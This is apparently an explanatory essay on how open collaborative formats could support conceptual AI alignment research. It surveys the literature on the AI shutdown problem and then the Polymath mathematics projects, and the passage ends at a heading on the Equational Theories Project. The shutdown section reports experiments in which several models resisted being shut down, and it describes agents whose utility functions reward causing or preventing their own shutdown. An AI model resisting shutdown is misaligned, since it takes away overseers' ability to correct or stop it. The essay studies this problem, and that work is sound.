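# Open collaborative formats for conceptual AI alignment research

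## What conceptual alignment research is and why it is hard to build on

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. This is difficult because designers can rarely write down everything they want, and because good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, and some prove theorems about idealised agents. Conceptual alignment research is more like philosophy, and deals with questions that no experiment or formal proof can yet settle. Researchers define terms such as "goal" and "deception", describe ways an advanced system could go wrong (threat models), and propose designs for systems that nobody can build yet.

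adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, divided the field in two under roughly this name. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws the line by asking how other people can evaluate a piece of work once it exists. Sometimes a number answers the question: a model predicts text better than the last one, or cheats less often. In what Carlsmith calls normal science the judgements are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics keep constraining them. Conceptual research is what people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or futurism. The talent it takes to produce the work is irrelevant to the definition. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, yet it falls outside the category, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

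Carlsmith's examples from alignment include early proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other, attempts to formalise what an agent is, and early arguments that advanced AI is dangerous. Some ideas about oversight and deception that began as pure argument are no longer purely conceptual, because researchers found ways to test them as models became more capable.

### Where experiment and proof stop

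Research on whether an AI system would resist being switched off shows both borders. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models tested (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. This work is empirical, so anyone who doubts the interpretation can change the prompt and run the experiment again.

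A designer cannot learn from such a run what preferences a much more capable system should have so that it would accept shutdown even when it could prevent it. The reason, according to Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that nobody can safely place such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to measure a proxy, such as honesty, and the conceptual part of their work is arguing that the proxy stands for the property they care about.

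A reader can verify that a theorem about shutdown follows from its assumptions. But the proof cannot establish that those assumptions describe any machine people will build, or that a formal definition of "useful" captures what people mean by the word.

### What a format has to do

Research is cumulative when researchers can find, trust, and build on earlier results without redoing them. Conceptual fields have a poor record of this. Carlsmith calls humanity's history of evaluating conceptual work pretty weak, with far more persistent disagreements than in the empirical sciences, although philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, describing much of alignment research as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. They worry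 about research done by AI systems, which they expect to contain undetected errors, but the same concern applies to research written by humans because it also relies on human judges.

Much therefore depends on the format, meaning the rules and tools for making, answering, storing and crediting contributions. Journals, wikis, comment threads and prize contests are all formats. For conceptual work to accumulate, a format has to let people share ideas they cannot yet fully defend. People are often badly placed to see what is wrong with their own proposals, and an idea held back until its author can defend it may never appear. The format also has to get ideas corrected, which means finding the error or counterexample and recording it where later readers of the idea will see it. Somebody then has to combine the scattered contributions into one current statement of what is known, refuted and open.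 Finally, a newcomer who missed the original conversation must be able to resume the work from that statement.

These demands conflict. Easy posting brings in more half-formed ideas and leaves more to consolidate, while standards strict enough to make the record trustworthy discourage people from sharing such ideas.

Three kinds of evidence bear on how well a format copes. Participation covers who contributed, how many stayed, and how much of the work a few core contributors did. Credit covers how the format attributes contributions and whether a university or employer would count them. Output quality covers whether the results were right, whether anyone used them, and whether the record is still usable. A format can do well on one and badly on another, as when a forum attracts many contributors but resolves no questions.

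### The shutdown problem, 2010 to 2026

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would try to get control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function, which scores outcomes, so that the AI would expect the same score whether or not the explosives went off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, with Armstrong among them, worked this into a model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether its programmers press the button, and acts again. Without a press it scores outcomes by N, its normal goals. After a press it scores them by S, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction:

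correction = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

Here E is the score the agent expects, given its first action. Such an agent shuts down on command and will give up nothing under N to change the chance that the button is pressed. But it will also give up nothing to make the machines it builds obey the button, and whenever it gets bad news, it gains by having the button pressed. Soares and colleagues left the problem open and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

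The philosopher Elliott Thornley took such a route in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which proposes agents with incomplete preferences. The agent ranks outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but it has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, and chooses between lengths at random. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will act as though it could not affect when it is shut down. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained small agents on this principle to collect coins in grid puzzles containing a button that delays shutdown. On unseen puzzles, the agents scored about 0.75 for both usefulness and neutrality between lengths. A language model given written versions of the puzzles scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

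Thorstad replied in June 2026 that making these agents safe reduces their performance, and that the argument for needing them depends on undefended assumptions.

### What a newcomer has to reassemble

This work looks like steady progress when told in order, but anyone who wants to add the next step has to work out that order first. The papers also model the problem differently. Armstrong's note uses sets of possible worlds, and Soares and colleagues use a three-step decision model. *Human Control* (2023) recasts the problem as a causal diagram with two decisions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats it as a signalling game in which the machine can block a shutdown instruction or cause one. A reader has to translate between these models before knowing whether two papers disagree.

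Beginners can find explanations elsewhere, such as Arbital's wiki page *Utility indifference* and the forum post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, whose author found the 2015 paper dry and its notation "clunky". Cullen and colleagues list seven rival approaches to shutdown, but they give each only a clause or so and make one general complaint, that many are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents. Readers must consult other sources to find the objection that defeated a particular approach. The proposal under discussion is also still changing. Thornley posted a fourth version in July 2026, the month after Thorstad's reply.

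Some of the history was not written down for years. Three of the four people behind the 2015 paper worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints MIRI's later account of how one fix after another failed. MIRI held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody produced a really good idea. One reader of this account thought of a solution almost at once, found no fault in it after a few more minutes, and posted it. A second reader suggested comparing it with Armstrong's old papers, and it turned out to be very close to utility indifference plus a known patch for the bad-news problem. The first reader took the post down because the idea was not new, but still maintained that it fully solved the narrow problem MIRI treats as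 open.

### Why correction is harder than in a proof

When a referee finds a gap in a proof, they can point everyone to the line where it occurs. The theorem remains unproved until the author repairs the gap, and in machine-checked mathematics a program checks whether the proof is complete. An objection to a conceptual argument can have several different effects, and the literature on AI shutdown contains an example of each.

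Some objections refute a claim. Suppose the agent in the 2015 paper gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. If it instead builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays untouched only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent that same amount after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Anyone can check this arithmetic, which shows that the formula rewards the agent for causing its own shutdown. The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest later turned this exchange of proposal and counterexample into a working method.

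Other objections are to an assumption rather than to the reasoning. In an earlier theorem, Thornley showed that under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcomes of staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad does not dispute the proof but questions one condition, that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what follows. He adds an opening move in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. An agent with some regard for human wishes would then mind defying the request, and would also treat it as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thornley had argued that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train. Thorstad replies that designers need to train it separately only if the agent already disregards people, which is the point in dispute. Whether the theorem describes the machines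 people are worried about remains unsettled, and the proof cannot settle it.

Other objections expose an ambiguous word. Cullen and colleagues define usefulness as the share of coins an agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Thorstad considers a run of two steps that a button extends to five. The trained agent picks between the two lengths at random, even though it could collect more coins in the longer run, and adding coins that only the longer run can reach makes the loss arbitrarily large. The agent still gets full marks for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues concede that total coins would fit the ordinary meaning better. But an agent that maximised total coins would prefer longer runs, and in their view that preference is what makes agents liable to resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's separate argument that agents like the trained one can be useful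 in the everyday sense. Thorstad's example looks like a serious defect under the everyday meaning but describes the behaviour the designers wanted under the formal one, so the two sides can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the proposal has failed.

Researchers also define the problem differently. Soares and colleagues set five requirements, including that the agent's own creations obey the button, while Thornley sets three. Thorstad confines the problem to cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and drops the rule against causing one's own shutdown because an agent about to do great harm perhaps ought to encourage it. MIRI now wishes it had called the problem a "preference-learning problem", because it wanted an AI whose goals people could keep correcting. By that standard, a machine that accepts shutdown perfectly might still not solve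 the original problem. An editor who wanted to mark one of these proposals "refuted" or "solved" would have to specify which version of the problem the label applies to, and would probably have to defend that choice.

### Research debt

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) use the title term for what builds up when nobody does this editing. They adapt it from "technical debt", which programmers use when software that was quick to write becomes hard to maintain. Research debt is the accumulated burden of ideas that were published but never digested, with poor explanations, awkward notation and abstractions that nobody has improved.

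They argue that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If N researchers all try to follow one another, each spends roughly a + bN effort, where a is the effort of explaining their own work and bN is the effort of understanding everyone else's. More care in explaining raises a and lowers b. As the group grows, bN outgrows a, people stop following everyone and specialise, and the field fragments. Good explanation can save a lot of time. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves close to 30 hours in total.

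This debt probably hinders conceptual alignment research more than it hinders mathematics. A mathematician can use a theorem without having digested its proof, because the theorem will still be true. But a reader who learns the utility-indifference formula without the story of the coin and the arm cannot tell from the formula that it does not work as claimed.

Olah and Carter doubt that good researchers keep their work obscure on purpose. Explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. The job therefore can't be delegated to non-experts, and no single textbook author has the energy to rework every idea in a field. Olah and Carter report that many people would like to do this work, but it has no career path because other researchers don't see it as a real contribution.

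## The Polymath projects: research mathematics in public comment threads

The Polymath projects are attempts to solve mathematical research problems in blog comment threads, where anyone can follow the work as it happens and contribute. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, started the first in 2009, and the project's wiki now lists sixteen. Olah and Carter complained that researchers get little credit for digesting other people's ideas. Polymath projects need this work constantly, because a thread without summaries soon grows too long for a newcomer to read.

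### Gowers's proposal

Gowers published the proposal on 27 January 2009, a day after the physicist Michael Nielsen posted a talk on how the internet might expand scientific collaboration. Nielsen (2009) reprinted most of the proposal, with comments, under Gowers's title, *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Mathematicians already knew how to share work that splits into thousands of pieces, such as the search for very large primes. Gowers wanted to know whether a large group could also solve a problem that does not split up naturally, the kind mathematicians usually tackle alone or in groups of two or three.

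He saw two ways a crowd might help. Solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and the more people think about it, the more likely one of them is to get lucky. Different people also know different things. One may notice that a speculative idea resembles a technique that worked elsewhere, and another may know that the lemma everyone hopes to prove is false. The right person can settle a small conjecture in minutes, but finding that person is often as much work as settling it yourself. Nielsen called this the "annoying little conjecture" problem.

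Gowers added twelve ground rules. Comments were to be short, and clear enough for other people to build on. He welcomed "stupid" comments, meaning ideas that were not fully thought through, and asked anyone who saw what was wrong with one to point it out politely, without using the word "stupid". People who felt sure they could answer a question in two weeks of private work were to explain why they thought it answerable, instead of working on it alone, and see whether the group got there sooner. Anyone who wanted to write out a full technical proof should ask first, and the result would ideally be a module, a short statement that others could use without understanding its proof. Any resulting paper would appear under a collective pseudonym with a link to the whole discussion, even if a handful of people had supplied most of the ideas.

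The list grew to fifteen rules after several days of comments from readers. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Ursula Martin and Alison Pease, 2013) quotes one that asks for each comment to be a "quantum of progress". The rules cover half-formed ideas and their correction quite thoroughly, but cover consolidation much less. Gowers said only that he might occasionally assess the discussion's progress, and start a new post if there was enough worth summarising.

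### The density Hales-Jewett theorem

The first problem concerned a generalisation of tic-tac-toe. On an ordinary three-by-three board, you can label each square with two digits, its row and then its column, from 11 to 33. You can fill at most six squares without completing a line. Leaving the diagonal 11, 22, 33 empty lets you fill six, and seven is impossible because each of the three rows must have an empty square.

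The theorem is about boards with more dimensions and longer sides. A board with n dimensions and k squares along each side has k^n squares, each labelled by a string of n digits from 1 to k. A combinatorial line is what you get by writing a string with one or more wildcards in it and letting all the wildcards run together from 1 to k. On the small board, 2x gives the row 21, 22, 23, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal does not count, because one digit would have to rise while the other fell. Write c(n,k) for the largest number of squares anyone can fill without completing a combinatorial line. The density Hales-Jewett theorem states that, for any fixed k,

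c(n,k) / k^n → 0 as n → ∞.

For any percentage, however small, filling that percentage of the squares on a board with enough dimensions always creates a line.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 using ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that seems far from combinatorics. Gowers proposed looking for a combinatorial proof of the case k = 3, using a strategy he had already taken as far as he could. Because the theorem was already known to be true, the project was a less risky experiment than an attack on an open conjecture would have been.

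### From the first comment to the paper

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February with a description of the problem, the rules, and 38 brief observations to start people off. In the first 24 hours, six people (four professors, a graduate student and a high-school teacher) left 24 comments, according to Michael Nielsen in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*. Four days in, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, started a parallel discussion on his own blog about the exact value of c(n,3) on small boards. On 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident the group had a combinatorial proof of the full theorem, though he had asked only for the case k = 3. By then the threads contained about 800 mathematical comments and 170,000 words.

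The group found the argument in 37 days and took roughly six months to write it up. Davide Castelvecchi, in Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* (2010), attributed part of the delay to the proof being scattered across hundreds of comments. The paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, and Tao's subproject produced a second paper. Meanwhile, the mathematician Tim Austin released another proof of the theorem and, according to Nielsen, cited the project as crucial to it.

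Participants had to improvise to do mathematics in blog comments. WordPress listed comments by time and could not sort them by subject. *'But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions'* (Barany, 2010) reconstructs from the threads how they coped. Gowers numbered the comments so that later ones could refer back, and participants began giving titles to lines of discussion within the single thread. After a poll and much debate, Gowers and Tao divided the work among several posts. This disrupted the numbering, so they gave each new thread its own range of numbers, starting at a multiple of 100. From comment 800 onwards, readers could reply directly beneath a comment, which kept follow-ups together and made it easy to see which remarks had attracted attention. WordPress turned one bracketed 48 into a smiling face, and most participants could not edit their comments after posting,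 so they could not correct mistyped formulas.

After every hundred comments or so, Gowers or Tao summarised the thread, turning loose suggestions into mathematical statements. In the second week, Nielsen set up a wiki for background material. By late March it had about 59 pages but only 11 registered contributors, plus some anonymous ones, so fewer people seem to have edited the wiki than commented on the thread.

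Barany argues that the medium also favored ideas that their authors could explain in a comment, and that an idea nobody else could follow risked being lost whatever its merits. That filter is reasonable when the aim is a proof that other people must be able to check. In conceptual alignment research, it might exclude an important idea that nobody can yet express clearly, although in any field, others can't build on an idea that only one person can follow.

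### Who did the work

In *The polymath project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) made the first statistical study of Polymath1. They mapped the references among 1,228 comments as a network, and counted a comment as important if it appeared on the project's own timeline of milestones, led towards a milestone, set off many replies, or usefully linked other contributions. They estimated each participant's seniority from Google Scholar citation counts.

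A small share of the participants wrote most of the content. Gowers and Tao were the most prolific, and their comments ranked among the most important. But almost everyone contributed something highly influential, including people who left only a few comments, and seniority did not predict how much a person's comments mattered. Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, interviewed Jason Dyer, an Arizona mathematics teacher and one of the amateurs. Dyer could not follow all the advanced arguments and worked instead on Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid. The puzzle did not relate to the theorem as Dyer and others had expected, but exploring it still helped the final proof significantly.

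The importance scores deserve some caution because participants, led by Tao, compiled the timeline themselves from March onwards, when they already had a good idea of what had worked. Reply counts also partly measure whom people wanted to reply to, and two of the candidates had Fields Medals. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, say that Cranshaw and Kittur should have done more to justify their measures of qualities such as leadership.

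Castelvecchi was less impressed by the breadth of participation and reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. This is compatible with Cranshaw and Kittur's finding, because six people can supply most of a proof while thirty others each supply one remark that somebody needed. Gowers, quoted by Nielsen, admitted that the project was larger than most mathematical collaborations but "could not really be described as massive".

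Published counts of the contributors range from 23 to 133. Nielsen counted 27 people who had made mathematical comments by 10 March and, by a stricter test later that month, 23 who had made notable contributions. Aron gives 39 contributors for the larger set of comments that Cranshaw and Kittur analysed, and Pease and colleagues write of fewer than fifty active participants. These figures are roughly consistent. The outlier comes from a personal project page, *an analysis of polymath 1*, which lists 133 contributors to about 1,270 comments over 112 days. That is only about 40 more comments than Cranshaw and Kittur had, too few to account for 94 more contributors, so a longer period can't explain the gap. The page may cover different threads, or may include the automatic links from other blogs that WordPress lists among the comments. The safest estimate is that between 25 and 40 people contributed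 mathematics.

Newcomers had a hard time because they had to read through the posts in chronological order, and nearly all the core contributors had joined very early. Splitting the work between Gowers's blog and Tao's succeeded, but attempts to run parallel discussions within either half mostly failed. The exception was an online reading group that Tao set up for the background literature.

### Can anyone spot a breakthrough as it happens?

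If moderators could tell which comments would matter, they could save everybody a lot of reading. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues (2016) tested whether this is possible. They compared the Polymath projects with the mini-polymaths, four events between 2009 and 2012 in which people used the same format to work on a question from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad questions are hard, but participants know that a solution exists and needs no advanced mathematics. Participants solved all four questions, each within 48 hours. Dozens of people took part in both kinds of project, so the comparison partly controls for differences between the participants.

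A few participants accounted for more of the activity in the research projects than in the Olympiad ones. Research comments generally came more slowly, but the fastest exchanges were faster than those in the Olympiad projects. Research comments were also more polite and stayed closer to the wording of the original problem. A program could distinguish research comments from Olympiad comments with about 90 percent accuracy, even when Kloumann and colleagues withheld all the words that revealed the topic.

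Breakthroughs were harder to identify. Kloumann and colleagues tried to predict which comments participants had marked as highlights. Their programs beat the baselines and did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics on the same task. The text of a comment predicted highlights better than the replies it received or the discussion leading up to it. This is in tension with Cranshaw and Kittur's use of replies as a sign of importance, and it should concern designers of any format that relies on readers' reactions to identify good ideas. Kloumann and colleagues add that Gowers's rules rewarded quick, incremental posting, which is not how most mathematicians do research, so their results may not apply to slower discussions.

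### Polymath8: the gaps between primes

The best documented of the later projects began in June 2013. Mathematicians have long conjectured that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. That spring, Yitang Zhang became the first to prove that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number. His number was 70,000,000, which he noted in the paper was not the best possible, and people immediately began to lower it. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects participants' own recollections, and much of what follows comes from them.

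Zhang's argument uses patterns of k whole numbers. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is useless for finding primes because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. Neither 3 nor any other prime rules out (0, 2, 6) in this way, so mathematicians call that pattern admissible. Zhang showed that if k is at least 3,500,000, any admissible pattern can be shifted to infinitely many places where it contains at least two primes. The gap between those two primes is at most the width of the pattern, so the bound could be improved by finding a narrower admissible pattern of the same length or by proving the result for a smaller k.

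The first improvements to Zhang's bound required only the first two pages of his paper. Replacing one crude estimate lowered the bound to 63,374,611, and Scott Morrison lowered it to 59,470,640 with a computer-assisted search. Mathematicians gathered in the comments on Morrison's blog post and, after a quick discussion, retroactively made the post the first thread of Polymath8.

By the second week of June the work had settled into what Tao calls a production line. Two of its five groups improved Zhang's estimates of how evenly the primes are spread out, and a third combined them. A fourth converted each improved estimate into a smaller k, and the fifth searched for the narrowest admissible pattern of length k. An improved estimate often led to a new record bound within a day. At the peak, participants posted about fifty comments a day. By the end of June the bound was under 7,000, and it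 eventually settled at 4,680, with k = 632.

The openness drew in experts who had not joined. Janos Pintz had optimised Zhang's constants in a separate preprint, and the group incorporated his work within a day or two, correcting some arithmetic. When k became so small that an error term everyone had ignored began to matter, Pintz supplied a better way of handling it. Another time, participants solved a calculus problem with Bessel functions and lowered k to 34,429, and then someone pointed out that the solution was already in the literature. In alignment, the reader who reinvented utility indifference learned of the earlier work in much the same way, from another reader. But the Polymath participants could use the older result immediately, since nobody disputed that it was correct.

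In October, as the group was proofreading its paper, James Maynard announced a better bound of 600, obtained by a new method. Maynard, who had been a graduate student when Zhang's result came out, had worked alone and avoided the project's topic so as not to compete with it. His method made the hardest part of Zhang's work unnecessary for the bound, and with it the hardest part of Polymath8's. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Maynard and the group published separately, then worked together on a second phase, which lowered the bound to 246, mostly through larger computations, and to 6 assuming a strong unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed.

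Both of the decisive ideas came from individuals working privately. The crowd was extremely good at improving them, and it also had ideas of its own. The conditional bound of 6, for example, depended on a trick that the participants found after weeks of being stuck just short of a threshold. But the project offers little support for the hope that an open thread will supply a field's next big concept.

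The paper on the first phase contained few errors. It ran to 163 pages in draft, three times the length of Zhang's, and the format had let people write it without anyone having to absorb the whole argument during the research. Emmanuel Kowalski, a professor at ETH Zurich, checked every line, recomputed every constant, and found one minor mistake. The referees found a few more. Kowalski thought this was remarkable and did not expect it to happen automatically. A paper of similar length by loosely organised authors, without a strong leader like Tao, might have serious errors where one person's section depends on another's. The Equational Theories Project later used a proof assistant to check the pieces instead.

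### Projects that stalled, and a count of successes

Polymath5 took on a conjecture of Paul Erdős about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. Erdős conjectured that in every such sequence, you can get a sum as far from zero as you like by choosing a step d and adding the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, up to some stopping point. The project started in January 2010 and had stopped by the end of 2012 with the conjecture unproved, so anyone assessing it in 2013 would have called it a failure. Tao proved the conjecture in 2015. One ingredient of his proof was a reduction from the Polymath5 threads, which shows, roughly, that it is enough to deal with sequences in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at positions m and n.

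Other Polymath projects got less far. Polymath4 looked for a fast way to produce large primes without using random choices. Its participants hoped to beat the square-root barrier, the running time that known methods could not improve on. According to the polymath blog, each component of their best approach ran below the barrier, but the whole approach did not. Polymath12, which worked on a conjecture of Gian-Carlo Rota, produced some partial bounds and then slowed down. Its organiser wrote on the polymath blog that the main participants had perhaps become busy with other priorities.

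| Project | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 (2009) | Combinatorial proof of density Hales-Jewett | Proof of the full theorem; two papers |
| Polymath4 (2009) | Fast deterministic method for finding primes | Modest partial result in a paper; main aim missed |
| Polymath5 (2010–12) | Erdős discrepancy problem | No proof; a reduction that Tao used in 2015 |
| Polymath7 (2012) | "Hot spots" conjecture for acute triangles | Stalled; some ideas reused in an outside paper |
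| Polymath8 (2013–14) | Smaller bound on prime gaps | 4,680, then 246 |
| Polymath12 (2017) | Rota's basis conjecture | Partial bounds; lost momentum |
| Polymath13 (2017) | Conjectures on intransitive dice | Draft proof of the main conjecture in one model |
| Polymath14 (2017) | Classifying homogeneous norms on groups | Solved in five days; one paper |

The number of successes depends on what one counts. The Polymath wiki records published results for four of its sixteen projects (1, 4, 8 and 14). It omits the dice result, which Gowers called "clearly publishable", and a later Polymath15 paper on a constant connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Including these brings the total to six. Polymath5 and Polymath7 contributed to papers that others wrote, so at least eight projects produced something that mathematicians could use. If success means doing what the project set out to do, five of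 the six succeeded and Polymath4 did not. That seems a respectable rate for open research problems, but the organisers chose problems they thought suitable and mostly judged for themselves when a project had succeeded.

Pease and colleagues say the projects failed because nobody found the necessary mathematical breakthrough, and do not blame the format. But the format may deserve some of the blame. Polymath's retrospective describes stalled projects in which the first ideas met obstacles and attention then fell below critical mass. Barany likewise thinks the later projects' success depended on keeping enough people involved. A lone mathematician can carry on after being stuck for a year, but a comment thread will have lost its readers by then. Even the failed projects left a record of their work, and Polymath5 shows how valuable that can be.

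In 2010, mathematicians and computer scientists also used the Polymath style and wiki to examine Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. They reached a strong consensus that its errors were unlikely to be fixable. The same method would probably not have ended the dispute between Thornley and Thorstad over shutdown, which is about whether an assumption is realistic.

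### Credit, and the fear of being second

Researchers usually keep a good idea to themselves in case a rival uses it to finish first. Gowers argued that a public thread encourages them to share it quickly instead, because every comment carries a name and a time and they worry that somebody else will post the idea first. Anyone who took a nearly complete solution from the thread and published alone would be easy to catch, since a referee could ask why the crucial lemma did not credit Polymath.

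Some of the testimony from Polymath8 supports this. Tao enjoyed the chance to hold the world record for prime gaps, however briefly, after ten minutes' work. Maynard posted ideas he had not fully thought through. In hindsight he considered some of them rather stupid, but judged others more useful than a polished version would have been a few days later. Philippe Michel, a professor in Lausanne, and three colleagues had a technical improvement to one of Zhang's estimates that was too small for a paper. Michel said that without the project they would never have dared publish it and would probably have forgotten it. But Maynard chose to stay out of the first phase, and Gowers himself doubted that anyone could persuade people to share good ideas about a prize as large as the Riemann hypothesis.

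The papers carry the name D.H.J. Polymath, after the initials of the first theorem, and link to the discussion. Online acknowledgements list the participants' names. This arrangement has never been fully settled. The journal that published the Polymath8 retrospective insisted on real names, and the organiser of Polymath12 wondered whether a paper on Rota's basis conjecture should be by R.B.C. Polymath instead. There is no rule for how much a person must do to count as an author, and no project manager decides, as one does in some sciences.

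The difficulty of assigning individual credit hardly matters for a senior professor. The mathematician Pace Nielsen was an assistant professor without tenure during Polymath8, and went in assuming that the time might not count towards promotion. He was happy to give D.H.J. Polymath all the credit but still considered himself a coauthor of the second phase, a status that is hard to record on a form. Maynard, who had no permanent post, expected hiring committees to have trouble judging his share. He accepted that because the project was so closely tied to work he had already done in his own name, a protection most junior participants would lack. Gowers later faced the same difficulty as the head of a research group. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (2025), he explains that he made little use of remote collaborators, partly because his doctoral students needed work they could call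 their own.

Mistakes were also public and permanent. Gergely Harcos, a professor in Budapest, posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false, and did not regret it, since that is how mathematicians work. Colleagues told Pace Nielsen they were impressed by his bravery. Most participants report that the embarrassment wore off, but these reports come from people who stayed. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate who followed the project from Memphis, kept quiet because he felt he had nothing to contribute, and suspected that many other students had done the same.

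A more detailed record of who did what might help junior researchers. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a programme, inspired by Polymath, in which students have worked together on unsolved problems since 2016, and introduces a dataset that labels their posts by function. The labels cover starting the discussion that led to a proof, contributing an idea or lemma towards it, asking a useful question, answering one, completing the proof, and claiming a proof that contains a significant error. Assigning most of these labels requires an accepted proof to work back from. Without one, somebody would have to decide which questions had been useful, and the people who asked them might disagree with the decision.

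### Which problems suited the format

Andrew Sutherland, an MIT researcher who joined the search for narrow patterns, lists four things that made Polymath8 a good candidate. The problem was famous, so recruiting was easy. The project had a clear numerical goal, and every small improvement changed the number. The work split into nearly independent parts, so when one slowed down, another could speed up. The project also had a leader who understood the whole of it. Sutherland does not claim that all four are necessary.

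This is quite different from what Gowers had proposed. He wanted to test problems that do not split naturally, and in Polymath1 the attempts to split the problem further mostly failed. The project that came nearest to industrial efficiency split into parts almost by itself. Each group on the production line needed only a number or a short statement from the one before it, so Gowers's rule about modules worked as he had hoped. One participant, Wouter Castryck, found it slightly uncomfortable to be a coauthor without understanding every detail. He could still contribute because the other groups' results were true whether or not he understood them.

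Conceptual alignment research has few results that one person could hand to the next in this way. It also has no equivalent of the current bound on prime gaps, which let participants and spectators see each day whether the project was making progress. Some narrower alignment tasks do suit this kind of collaboration, such as finding a case in which a precisely stated proposal fails.

Leadership is harder to assess. Tao told Aron that a project does not need a famous mathematician, only someone willing to put a fair amount of time and energy into keeping the discussion coherent. Justin Cranshaw suspected that graduate students came partly for the chance to work with Tao and Gowers. Because those two ran the best-known successes, the record is not enough to separate the effect of their fame from the effect of their work. The first phase of Polymath8 took several months of Tao's time, and he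 put another research project aside to do it.

### The AI pilots of 2026

Several mathematicians have now proposed including AI systems in the threads. In April 2026 Gil Kalai announced a pilot with Nissan Hajaj of Google Research and the physicist Ido Kaminer in *Polymath News and AI*, on the Polymath blog. *Polymath Plus AI* (Hajaj and Kaminer, 2026), written jointly with Kalai, describes the plan more fully, and the format is much like that of the 2009 threads. A post states the problem and links to the discussion so far. Each AI agent gets a standard prompt to write a comment of three or four paragraphs with a new idea, a criticism, a counterexample or a computer experiment. At first people would set up the posts by hand, and agents would later connect to the site directly. Hajaj also imagines AI reviewing and moderating the threads, but the pilot does not include this.

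Gowers had proposed a new project of his own in March, in *Group and semigroup puzzles and a possible Polymath project*. It concerns strings of four letters and a few rules for rewriting them. The question is whether any algorithm can always tell if the rules reduce a given string to nothing. Someone proposes an algorithm, and everyone else looks for a string on which it fails. If they find one, someone improves the algorithm. If they keep failing to find one, the group tries to prove that the algorithm always works. Gowers had gone through this process a couple of times himself and had an algorithm that solved every puzzle he gave it. Nobody can dispute a string on which the algorithm fails, and any number of people or programs can search for one at the same time.

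Neither plan appears to have led to a theorem so far. Gowers's blog had no follow-up to the proposal by mid-August 2026. By late June, the only comment under Kalai's notice was from someone who claimed to have made the Riemann hypothesis obsolete. Meanwhile, AI systems were solving hard problems without a crowd. The August post on Gowers's blog starts from OpenAI's announcement that it had solved ten major problems.

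Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*, a separate project whose team includes Gowers and Jason Dyer, plans to use AI to contribute ideas and to manage the discussion. Help with managing discussion would matter more to alignment researchers, who have plenty of ideas but few people willing to spend months summarising them. The project's description reports no results yet for either use.

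## The Equational Theories Project: contributions checked by machine

Few projects can count on a volunteer to check a paper line by line, as Emmanuel Kowalski did for the first Polymath8 paper. The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched on 25 September 2024, instead required contributors to enter their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formally written proof). *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people settled about 22 million small questions in algebra this way.

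### Laws that imply other laws

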